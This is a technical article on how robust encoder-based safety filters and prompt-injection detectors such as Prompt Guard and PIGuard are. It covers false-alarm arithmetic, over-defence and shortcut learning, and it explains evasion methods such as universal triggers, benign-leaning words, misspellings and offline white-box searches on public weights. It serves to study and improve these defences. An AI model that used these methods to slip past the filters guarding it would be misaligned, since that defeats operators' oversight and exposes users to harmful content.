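# How robust are fine-tuned encoder classifiers used as safety filters?

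## How an encoder safety filter works and what robustness means

A safety filter is a program that checks text entering or leaving a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, and blocks text that looks harmful or manipulative. Companies that run large language models often add a second, far smaller model solely to detect requests for dangerous help, abusive replies, or prompt injection, which is text meant to override the instructions a developer or user gave the language model.

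Many of these small models are encoder classifiers, which read a whole text at once, turn it into a vector (a list of numbers) and output a score for each label, such as "benign" and "malicious". This family of models goes back to BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. One example is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes as one part of a guardrail system that Meta uses in production.

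Such filters tend to do well on test texts that resemble their training data. It is harder to say how well they do when the text changes, either because real users write differently from the training examples or because somebody is trying to get past the filter. Researchers call this robustness, a word that covers several quite different properties. This section first explains how a filter works, because the ways it can fail follow from that.

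### From a message to a verdict

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page. The application sends the text through the filter before the assistant's language model (the guarded model) receives any of it.

The filter's tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The original BERT has a list of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several. The tokenizer simply looks up tokens in the list before any neural network runs, so a change that a human would barely notice can give the network quite different input. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token at the front.

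The model then converts each token into a vector that represents both the token and its position. In the smaller BERT, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, both before and after it, which is why the model is called "bidirectional". The vector for "kill" at the start of a sentence can therefore depend on whether "the process" or "my neighbour" comes after it. This isn't possible in a GPT-style model, where a token's vector can draw only on the text before it.

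After the last layer, the vector at the classification token stands for the text as a whole. Call this pooled vector $C$. A single linear layer, a grid of weights $W$ with one row per label, turns it into one raw score per label, and the softmax function squeezes the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$z = WC, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores are 2.0 for "malicious" and −1.0 for "benign", the malicious score is about 0.95. The formula does not guarantee that an input with this score has a 95% chance of being an attack.

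In the last step, the filter compares the score with a threshold and blocks the text if the score is higher. The web page in the example is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but reaches the assistant at 0.99. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for prompt injection, in which benign queries pass through unaltered and malicious ones trigger a refusal. The filter in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is also stateless, meaning that it has no memory of earlier requests and gets no feedback from the guarded model.

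Long inputs can be a problem for these filters because older encoders take at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder that takes up to 8,192 tokens, but Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page still lists a 512-token window and recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. Each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-segment documents.

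### Where the weights come from

Training happens in two stages. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. This requires no labeled data. The resulting network encodes a lot of general information about language but has not learned to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. Devlin and colleagues note that the pooled vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until fine-tuning.

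Fine-tuning adds the linear layer and continues training on labelled examples. For each text, the network computes its scores, and the training program measures how badly they fit the correct label $y$ with the loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the correct label's score. The loss is near zero when that score is near 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The program then slightly adjusts all the weights, in the old layers as well as the new one, to lower the loss. Shire and Kim's recipe is typical. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT from Microsoft, for three passes over 27,093 labelled prompts in batches of 16, and kept the version from during training that did best on a separate validation set. Fine-tuning takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues report that every result in their paper can be reproduced within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI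 processors, starting from the pre-trained model.

Fine-tuning can lower the loss by using any feature that separates the labels in the training set. If a word appears mostly in the harmful examples, giving it a lot of weight lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with harm. A filter that relies on such shortcuts can score very well on texts from the same source as the training data. It can also block a harmless text that superficially resembles an attack, an error known as over-defence.

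The operator chooses the threshold after training. Shire and Kim tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the best F1 (a summary score, defined below) on the validation set. Jacob and colleagues instead chose what share of harmless texts they were willing to block and used the threshold that produced that share. People who download a finished filter often use 0.5.

### Input filters, output filters and decoder guards

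An input filter checks what goes to the guarded model, and an output filter checks what comes back. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, argue that these are distinct tasks because users mostly ask for things and models mostly provide them. In their example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but a model's answer that recommends stealing one from a zoo is unsafe. Some filters do only one of these tasks. Prompt Guard 2, for example, screens prompts and is not designed to judge responses, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page. LeanGuard, an encoder that Na (2026) trained in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, does both. It has three linear layers on the same pooled vector, which separately classify whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply complies or refuses.

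Output filtering is hard to time because a language model writes its reply token by token and the user may be reading along. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) updates its score after every new token, which takes little computation because its design is partly recurrent. In a bidirectional encoder, however, each new token can change the vectors of all the earlier ones, so the filter has to wait for the complete reply or repeatedly reprocess the text as it grows.

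The main alternative to an encoder is a decoder guard, a larger generative model fine-tuned to generate its verdict as text. Llama Guard, an early example, has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with 110 million in the smaller version of BERT. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories of harm. Its prompt includes the policy, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. An ordinary encoder classifier has its labels built into the last layer, so a new policy requires new training data.

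The main reason to use an encoder is that it needs only one pass through a small network. A decoder guard needs a further pass for nearly every token it generates, and guards that write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict may generate hundreds. The gap narrows when the decoder generates very little. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for example, outputs a single decision token and takes less than a tenth of a second. Still, a filter that runs on every message has to use little compute. The model card for the first Prompt Guard, on Microsoft Azure's *Prompt Guard 86M* page, describes it as small enough to run before every model call and to deploy without GPUs, the processors that large models need. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, also argue for encoders as always-on first-stage filters, but find that larger decoder guards perform better on model replies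 and on text in many languages.

### Counting the errors

A filter can go wrong in two ways. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through, and recall is one minus that. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Precision looks at the same events from the other end: of all the alarms, what share are right? F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

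$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common attacks are. For example, a filter that most people would call good, with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01, might receive a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
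| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are correct, a precision of about 9%. Better recall would hardly help, because precision would still be about 9% if the filter caught every attack. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001 would raise precision to 49%, and reaching 90% would require a false positive rate of roughly one in 9,500.

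*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the same arithmetic to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A safety filter usually blocks messages automatically, with no officer to check the alarms, so the people harmed are the 9,990 whose ordinary messages were blocked.

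F1 has the same problem. The filter above has an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that is half attacks, but the same filter has an F1 of 0.16 on the traffic in the table. Shire and Kim's test set is 53% attacks, and similar mixes are normal in research because a set with one attack per thousand would have to be enormous. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that the false negative and false positive rates do not change with the base rate. They are therefore safer to apply from one setting to another.

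They are only safe if the harmless texts are of the same kind, though. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that looks respectable by a common measure, scoring a random attack higher than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of harmless cases chosen because they resemble attacks. A false positive rate is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the harmless texts used to measure it.

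This is why Jacob and colleagues insist on very low false positive rates. They also point out that users in plain chat have little reason to inject instructions against themselves, so a provider that screens all its traffic faces a huge volume of text with almost no prompt injection in it. Lowering the false positive rate also means missing more attacks. At a rate of 0.1%, their detector caught 65% of the injections in their benchmark, far more than earlier detectors did. If one message in a thousand were an attack, about 40% of its alarms would be correct and about a third of the attacks would get through. Another option is to limit checks to high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests for defences against impersonation.

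### Four meanings of "robust"

Papers on safety filters use "robust" for at least four properties, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

One meaning of robustness is tolerance of noise in the training labels, since both people and models make labeling mistakes. Na flipped a growing share of LeanGuard's training labels at random and found that F1 fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted. This is a good result for anyone with a messy dataset. But the test texts were unchanged, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the filter catches messages rewritten to get past it.

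Another kind of robustness is performance under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the texts a classifier trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a filter trained on chat messages may be used on legal documents or computer code. Nobody chose these texts to fool the filter, but it can still miss attacks or raise many false alarms. Testing for shift means collecting texts from the new setting and measuring the filter's performance on them, and the result is specific to that setting.

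Robustness against a deliberate adversary is a different matter, because an adversary goes looking for the errors. A miss rate of 5% sounds small as an average. Someone who can draw fourteen independent attempts from the same pool of attacks has a better than even chance of getting one through, and an attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer. The average is the wrong quantity here. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what has become the standard replacement, working with image classifiers. For each input $x$ with correct label $y$, write down a set $S(x)$ of changed versions that the attacker may use, and count the worst one. For a filter $f$ that gives a verdict, this becomes

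$$\text{adversarial error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. A text counts as a failure if even one permitted version of it gets the wrong verdict. (Mądry and colleagues use the loss where this formula has the wrong-or-right count, and they train the network to make the worst-case loss as small as possible.)

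Adversarial error depends on the choice of $S$. If $S$ contains only the original text, adversarial error is the same as ordinary error, and enlarging $S$ can raise the error but never lower it. A claim that a filter is robust to attack is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set, and two papers that use different sets have measured different things. For images, a convenient choice is to let every pixel change by a tiny amount. Text has no equally convenient choice because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The set must also include only texts that keep the original's correct label, since a rewrite that removes the harmful request from a message has not evaded the filter.

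The sets are also too large to check in full. If an attacker can replace any three tokens in a 100-token message with any others from BERT's list of 30,000, there are about $4 \times 10^{18}$ possible versions. An experimenter can only search for versions that fool the filter, and the search may miss some. Attack experiments therefore give only a lower bound on the adversarial error.

Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given text $x$, no version in $S(x)$ changes the verdict. The share of test texts whose verdict is wrong or lacks such a proof is an upper bound on the adversarial error, however strong the attack. The guarantee covers only versions in $S(x)$, and it ensures that the verdict stays the same, not that it is correct. Mądry and colleagues use the word "guarantee" for what a small worst-case loss would imply, but they estimated that worst case with a strong search method,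 so their reported accuracies are results of attack experiments, not proofs.

### Kinds of change and kinds of attacker

Research on text filters mostly studies a few kinds of changes to the input. Character changes alter the spelling or encoding of words through typing errors, look-alike letters or invisible symbols, which changes the tokens the classifier receives. Paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Added text leaves the harmful message intact and places other material before, after or within it. A universal trigger is a short piece of added text that changes how the classifier labels many different inputs, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

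Tests also differ in whether the attacker can respond to the filter. In a static test, the experimenter prepares a fixed set of attacks without feedback from the filter. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the input in response to the defence and tries again. PIDS-Bench describes itself as static, and Shire and Kim treat adaptive attackers as a separate setting. Static tests are easy to run and repeat. A bad result on one is informative, but a good result is weaker evidence because real attackers can adapt. The Prompt Guard model card states that the filter "is not immune to adaptive attacks".

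Robustness also depends on how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists white-box and black-box evasion as separate classes. A white-box attacker has the filter's weights and can calculate which changes would lower the malicious score fastest. A black-box attacker can only send texts and see the output, which is sometimes a score but often just a verdict, and so has much less information. In image experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the same network kept 46% accuracy against a white-box attacker and 64% against weaker attackers without access to it.

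The white-box case is the realistic one for many encoder filters because anyone can download their weights. If a developer deploys the public version unchanged, an attacker can search for a working attack on their own machine, and the first text they send to the real filter may already get past it. Meta advises developers to fine-tune Prompt Guard 2 on data from their own application. That would leave an attacker with only an approximate copy, but attacks built on one model often work on a similar one.

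## Universal triggers and PIGuard: classifiers that rely on single words

An attack that transfers between models is even more dangerous if it works on any message. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for such attacks. Their universal triggers, added to the start or end of a text, push the model towards a chosen output.

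Write $t \oplus x$ for the text $x$ with the trigger $t$ added. The attacker must choose a single $t$ for all texts, which can never do more damage than choosing the best $t$ for each text separately:

$$\max_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(t \oplus x)\neq y]\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t}\ \mathbf{1}[f(t \oplus x)\neq y]\Big]$$

A universal trigger is a serious problem for a filter, even though it is in theory the weaker attack, because the person who finds one can post it online and anyone else can copy it without access to the model.

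### How far accuracy fell

Wallace and colleagues had the weights of the networks they attacked, and they tested the triggers on texts they had not used to find them. The most modern classifiers they attacked used ELMo, a method slightly older than BERT for turning words into vectors that depend on context, and none was a fine-tuned BERT. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to how easily triggers would fool a current safety filter.

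One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Adding three words cut a network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The experimenters excluded openly emotional words, such as "amazing", from the triggers. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, with accuracy on positive reviews at 46% after adding one word and 13% after adding ten. The ELMo-based network was more resistant, but a single made-up word of four characters still cut its accuracy from about 90% to about 52%.

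The other classification task, natural language inference, gives the model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues list five words, each of which was tested by adding it to the front of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence does follow (the "entailment" label), each word cut the accuracy of three networks from about 90% to below 2%. Accuracy fell by 64 to 81 points on average for "neutral" pairs, and by only 8 to 19 for contradictions.

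Wallace and colleagues used two of those three networks to find the words. The third, which they kept out of the search, lost 90 points on entailment pairs, slightly more than the other two. Triggers transferred less consistently between networks on a task where models answer questions about a paragraph. A trigger for "who" questions produced the attacker's chosen answer 48% of the time on the network used to build it, and between 4% and 22% of the time on three others. Wallace and colleagues also built a trigger that made a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, write racist text. It worked nearly as often on a version three times the size.

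Most of these triggers were gibberish, which simple checks can detect, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes successful triggers that look natural to people, so a filter can't count on attackers writing gibberish.

### Why one word can be enough

Wallace and colleagues trace the inference results to the training data. They ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information with each label, which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict:

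$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

All ten trigger words they list for the "contradiction" label rank above the 97th percentile for that label. They then took three words from the top of the ranking, without any search against the model, and each cut one network's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%. This is good evidence for their explanation, because word counts alone were enough to find words that break the classifier.

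Researchers call the underlying fault shortcut learning. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a training set has 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. Many of the attacks happen to come from one polite author, so "kindly" appears in 200 attacks and only 5 harmless messages. Many of the harmless messages come from a cooking site, so "recipe" appears in 200 of them and only 5 attacks. A very simple classifier could give each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two classes:

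$$w_{\text{kindly}} = \ln\frac{200/500}{5/500} = \ln 40 \approx 3.7, \qquad w_{\text{recipe}} \approx -3.7$$

The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a sum $s$, and the malicious score is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A harmless request whose weights add up to −2 scores 0.12. Adding "kindly" raises the score to 0.84, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the request. An attack whose weights add up to 2 scores 0.88, but adding "recipe" lowers the score to 0.16 and the attack gets through. The meaning of the message makes no difference in either case. An attack that doesn't contain "kindly" may also get through if the classifier learned little else.

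A fine-tuned encoder can use context instead of adding up fixed weights, but training encourages this only if the data contains enough examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the toy data, five polite harmless messages in a thousand would encourage it only weakly.

Word counts explain only part of what Wallace and colleagues found. On the question-answering task, words picked from the ranking worked only slightly better than adding the attacker's answer alone. The researchers also had little success forcing the "entailment" label. They suspect the networks chose it when the two sentences shared many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

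### NotInject: the same fault as a false alarm

While an attacker would look for words like "recipe", ordinary users run into words like "kindly". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) measured how often prompt injection detectors block harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks, and trained their own detector to do this less. The later version of the paper, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), is called *PIGuard*, as is the detector. The detector's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, attributes the name change to licensing issues and lists 18,276 downloads in a month.

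Their test set, NotInject, has 339 harmless sentences. Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three. After another automatic check, the researchers reviewed every sentence by hand to make sure it was harmless. A typical false alarm is a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in their code.

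Li and Liu report accuracies, which the table converts into error rates. The last two columns each average two test sets.

| Detector | NotInject sentences blocked | Ordinary harmless texts blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 8.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
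| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (decoder guard) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o (general language model) | 13.3% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |

Li and Liu compare the NotInject accuracies with the 50% that random guessing would give. This is a poor baseline because the set contains no attacks, so a filter that never blocks anything would be 100% accurate. Llama Guard 3 comes close to never blocking: it blocked one of the 339 sentences and missed 72% of the attacks. Among the older detectors, those that blocked nearly all of NotInject missed few attacks, and those that blocked less of it missed about half or more. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports the same trade-off between two detectors fine-tuned from the same base encoder. ProtectAI v2 blocked 4.2% of harmless texts and caught 8% of indirect injections (instructions hidden in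 documents or web pages), while the second version of Deepset's detector blocked 82.4% of harmless texts and caught 99.8% of indirect injections.

The attack words may also not cause all of these false alarms, since Deepset and Fmops block two thirds of ordinary harmless text anyway. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the PIGuard paper, tested this by deleting the attack words from the 113 sentences that contain three of them. ProtectAI v2's false alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words explain more than half of its false alarms. Prompt Guard 2's rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%, so they explain about 85%. But Deepset's rate barely moved, from 87.6% to 86.7%. Its detector seems to flag almost any text that differs from its harmless training examples, so correcting its response to single words would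 help very little.

NotInject has limits as a test of everyday use. A language model wrote every sentence around a chosen word, and Li and Liu warn that the set may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. (Shire and Kim tested detectors on real user prompts, as a later section describes.) The three groups of sentences also differ in subject matter as well as in the number of attack words. The one-word group has 58 everyday questions and 16 technical ones, while the three-word group has 19 and 41. PIGuard's false alarms rise from 8.8% in the one-word group to 18.6% in the three-word group, but the technical subject matter may account for some of that rise.

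### How PIGuard's training works

PIGuard is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, like many other detectors. Li and Liu collected training texts from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers use, such as spreadsheets and log files, were rare in this collection, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more attacks in 17 formats. The final training set has about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 attacks.

Their remedy for over-defence starts with a detector trained in the normal way. They feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags must have picked up too much weight. GPT-4o-mini then writes about 1,000 harmless texts that each contain one to three of these tokens, chosen at random, and another automatic check removes anything suspicious. Li and Liu add these texts to the training set (the paper lists 762 in the final data) and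 train a new detector from scratch. In the toy example, this would mean adding hundreds of harmless messages that say "kindly", until the word no longer separates the two classes.

Retraining the detector from scratch worked much better than continuing to train it. The detector blocked 35.7% of NotInject before the repair, 31.9% after Li and Liu continued training it, and 12.7% after they retrained it from scratch. They don't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a network that already relies on a shortcut has low loss on most of its training texts, so further training changes it little.

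Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free" and stress that it uses no over-defence dataset. That is true of the word list, which comes from the detector's own mistakes, but the same language model wrote both the repair texts and the test sentences, from the same prompt and with the same pattern of one, two or three words. NotInject is therefore a fairly easy test for PIGuard. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard* gives an even lower false positive rate on NotInject, 8.4%, but attaches a contamination warning.

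### Do misses fall along with false alarms?

The headline result suggests that they do. Compared with ProtectAI v2, the best earlier open detector by average accuracy, PIGuard blocks far less of NotInject and misses 23% of attacks instead of 51%. The average of its three accuracies is 83.5%, against 63.8% for ProtectAI v2. (The "30.8%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the ratio of these two numbers; the difference is about 20 percentage points.)

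However, the drop in misses probably comes more from PIGuard's training on similar text than from its repair for over-defence. Li and Liu average results on two sets of attacks. On PINT, a benchmark from the company Lakera, PIGuard catches 86.4% and ProtectAI v2 catches 88.5%. The whole gain comes from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, where PIGuard catches 68.3% and ProtectAI v2 only 8.7%. PIGuard's training data includes examples from BIPIA's training half. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in that data, about half of them with attacks inserted, but none of the attack strings from BIPIA's test half.

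A fairer test compares PIGuard with the same detector trained without the repair texts. The table combines two of Li and Liu's experiments to show how the results change with the number of these texts.

| Repair texts generated | NotInject sentences blocked | Ordinary harmless texts blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
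| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 28.9% |

The first 500 texts reduce every kind of error, perhaps because the detector has to learn better evidence of an attack once it can no longer rely on easy words. Going from 500 texts to 2,000 cuts false alarms on NotInject by another 18 points but raises misses by more than 9 points, and the detector then misses more attacks than it did without the repair. The last 1,000 texts barely change false alarms on ordinary harmless text.

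Using a little of the repair reduced both faults, but using a lot reduced one and worsened the other. At the amount Li and Liu chose, misses are 1.4 points lower than without the repair. That difference is small enough to be noise, and they give no error margins. They chose 1,000 because it had the best average on the same benchmarks that they use for their main results, which slightly inflates those results. Their method still compares well with an older remedy for shortcuts that they also tried, which reduced NotInject false alarms by about as much but raised misses from 24% to 34%.

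These experiments also don't control for the threshold. Adding harmless texts to the training set tends to lower the malicious score of every text, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. Distinguishing a better detector from a more lenient one requires comparing the versions at the same false positive rate, but Li and Liu report only the detectors' default verdicts.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report that training a detector on data they generated for specific applications greatly reduced both missed attacks and false alarms on their own test sets. The data included attacks as well as harmless texts for each application, so the result fits the view that detectors miss fewer attacks when they are trained on more relevant ones.

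### PIGuard on other people's tests

Liu's tests suggest that single words were only one of PIGuard's shortcuts. Liu ran it on tool outputs, the text an AI agent gets back from programs such as calendars and databases. It blocked 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, a simulated office environment, which would have stopped about 60% of the agent's tasks. One blocked output was a short confirmation that a password had been updated. It contained no instructions, but PIGuard gave it a malicious score of 1.00. In another test, Liu deleted the field names from the tool outputs and left the values. PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and it caught about the same share of attacks, so the layout of the text was causing most of those false alarms.

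Its misses depend just as heavily on the setting. Liu set the threshold separately for each benchmark so that PIGuard blocked 1% of harmless texts. It then caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, and 52.7% of those in a third benchmark, built from simulated customer service records. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the third benchmark's 62 attack instructions as short standalone prompts, so Liu could check whether it had memorised their wording. It caught 52.1% of the texts with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of the texts with a new one. PIGuard evidently didn't find attacks in these records by recognising familiar strings, and Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than familiar wording.

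*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) also points to the training data. As released, PIGuard caught 24% of injections that take effect immediately and 47% of those that wait for a later condition. After further fine-tuning on examples of both kinds, it caught about 94% of each. So a network of this size can learn to recognise these attacks, but removing the excess weight from a list of words did not teach it to do so.

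All of these tests used static attacks; a later section covers PIGuard against an attacker who adapts. None of this work reports searching for universal triggers against the same detector with and without the repair, which would be the most direct test of whether the repair also protects against them. There is reason to doubt that the repaired detector would do much better, because Li and Liu's token check finds only tokens that push the score towards "attack". A token that pushes it towards "benign", like "recipe" in the toy example, gets the correct label when it stands alone, so the check misses it. The repair might even add a shortcut, since its texts are all harmless and all come from one language model, and the detector could learn to treat that model's style as a sign of harmlessness. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues found one label that single words could hardly ever force,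 and "benign" may be similar if a detector assigns it mainly when it finds no sign of an attack.

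## Prompt Guard and the problem of altered characters

If a classifier relies on a few telltale words, a single wrong letter can stop it from recognising them.

### What happens to a misspelled word

BERT's tokenizer has a single token for "beautiful", but it splits the misspelling "beuatiful" into fragments, perhaps "be", "uat" and "iful". Each fragment's vector reflects all the other words that contain it, so none of the vectors has much to do with beauty. The network's later layers can sometimes infer the intended word from context, but BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, which contain few misspellings to learn this from. The fine-tuning data may not contain the misspelled word at all.

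The guarded model's tokenizer also breaks the altered text into fragments. But the guarded model is far larger than the filter, and its developers trained it on far more text, much of it badly spelled, so it can often recover the meaning. This difference makes the attack dangerous, because a change that confuses both models gets past the filter but achieves nothing.

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted symbols to break up the words in several families of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training). On average, the share that got past Llama Guard rose from 70% to 90%, but the share that also drew a harmful answer from the guarded model, a small Llama 3, fell from 9.2% to 6.7%. Results varied a lot between families, and for one of them the share that did both rose from 10% to 16%. A stronger guarded model would presumably understand more of the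 altered text.

### One letter against BERT

The best-known early measurements come from Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They fine-tuned BERT to classify one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative, then let an attacker change one character per review. The attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker could not alter the first or last letter of a word, very common words, or words of fewer than four letters.

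This set of changes is small enough to search completely, so the one-character result is the exact adversarial error for the set. For two characters, the experimenters kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second, so a better search could do more damage. They also asked people to judge 50 altered reviews that the classifier had misclassified. The original sentiment was still clear in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

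Their main defence is a word recogniser, a small separate network that predicts the correct spelling of every word before the text reaches BERT. They tried three ways of handling a word it doesn't recognise: leave it as it is, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent with each defence.

| Defence | No attack | One character changed | Two characters changed |
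|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on misspellings that fooled the classifier | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words made neutral | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

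Altering one character lowered BERT's accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best recogniser recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two percentage points.

Pruthi and colleagues found that a simple whole-word network was less accurate than BERT on clean reviews, scoring 79.2%, but more accurate under attack, scoring 58.6%, even though BERT reads word fragments and some of these survive a misspelling. The whole-word model turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same "unknown word" token, while BERT turns each one into a different sequence of fragments, and the attacker can try them all. A nine-letter word has only six possible swaps of neighbouring inner letters but about 200 possible insertions, which fits with the finding that added letters reduced BERT's accuracy more than swapped ones (to 46.2%, against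 64.1%).

Pruthi and colleagues call this quantity sensitivity. Take a sentence, make every permitted change to one of its words, run the results through the recogniser, and count how many different inputs the classifier ends up with:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of different inputs to the classifier}}{\text{number of altered versions}}\right]$$

The recogniser that leaves unknown words unchanged gets 10.2% of words wrong, and the one that replaces them with a neutral word gets 10.6% wrong. Their sensitivities differ much more, at 30.3% and 11.3%, and BERT's accuracy under a one-character attack is 68% with the first and 75% with the second. Giving the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from evidently helps, even when the recogniser is no better at correcting misspellings.

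The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so swapping inner letters doesn't change its input. If it also replaces unknown words with a neutral word, BERT receives the same text with or without the swaps, and its verdict can't change. Accuracy under swaps was 88.3%, the same as with no attack. This is a small example of certified robustness, obtained by discarding information that the attacker could have used.

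I would be careful about applying these numbers to safety filters. One word often decides the sentiment of a one-sentence review, whereas a jailbreak can contain hundreds of words and plenty of other evidence, but a real attacker isn't limited to changing one or two characters. Pruthi and colleagues also trained the recogniser on the same four kinds of misspelling they used in the attack.

### Prompt Guard and its successor

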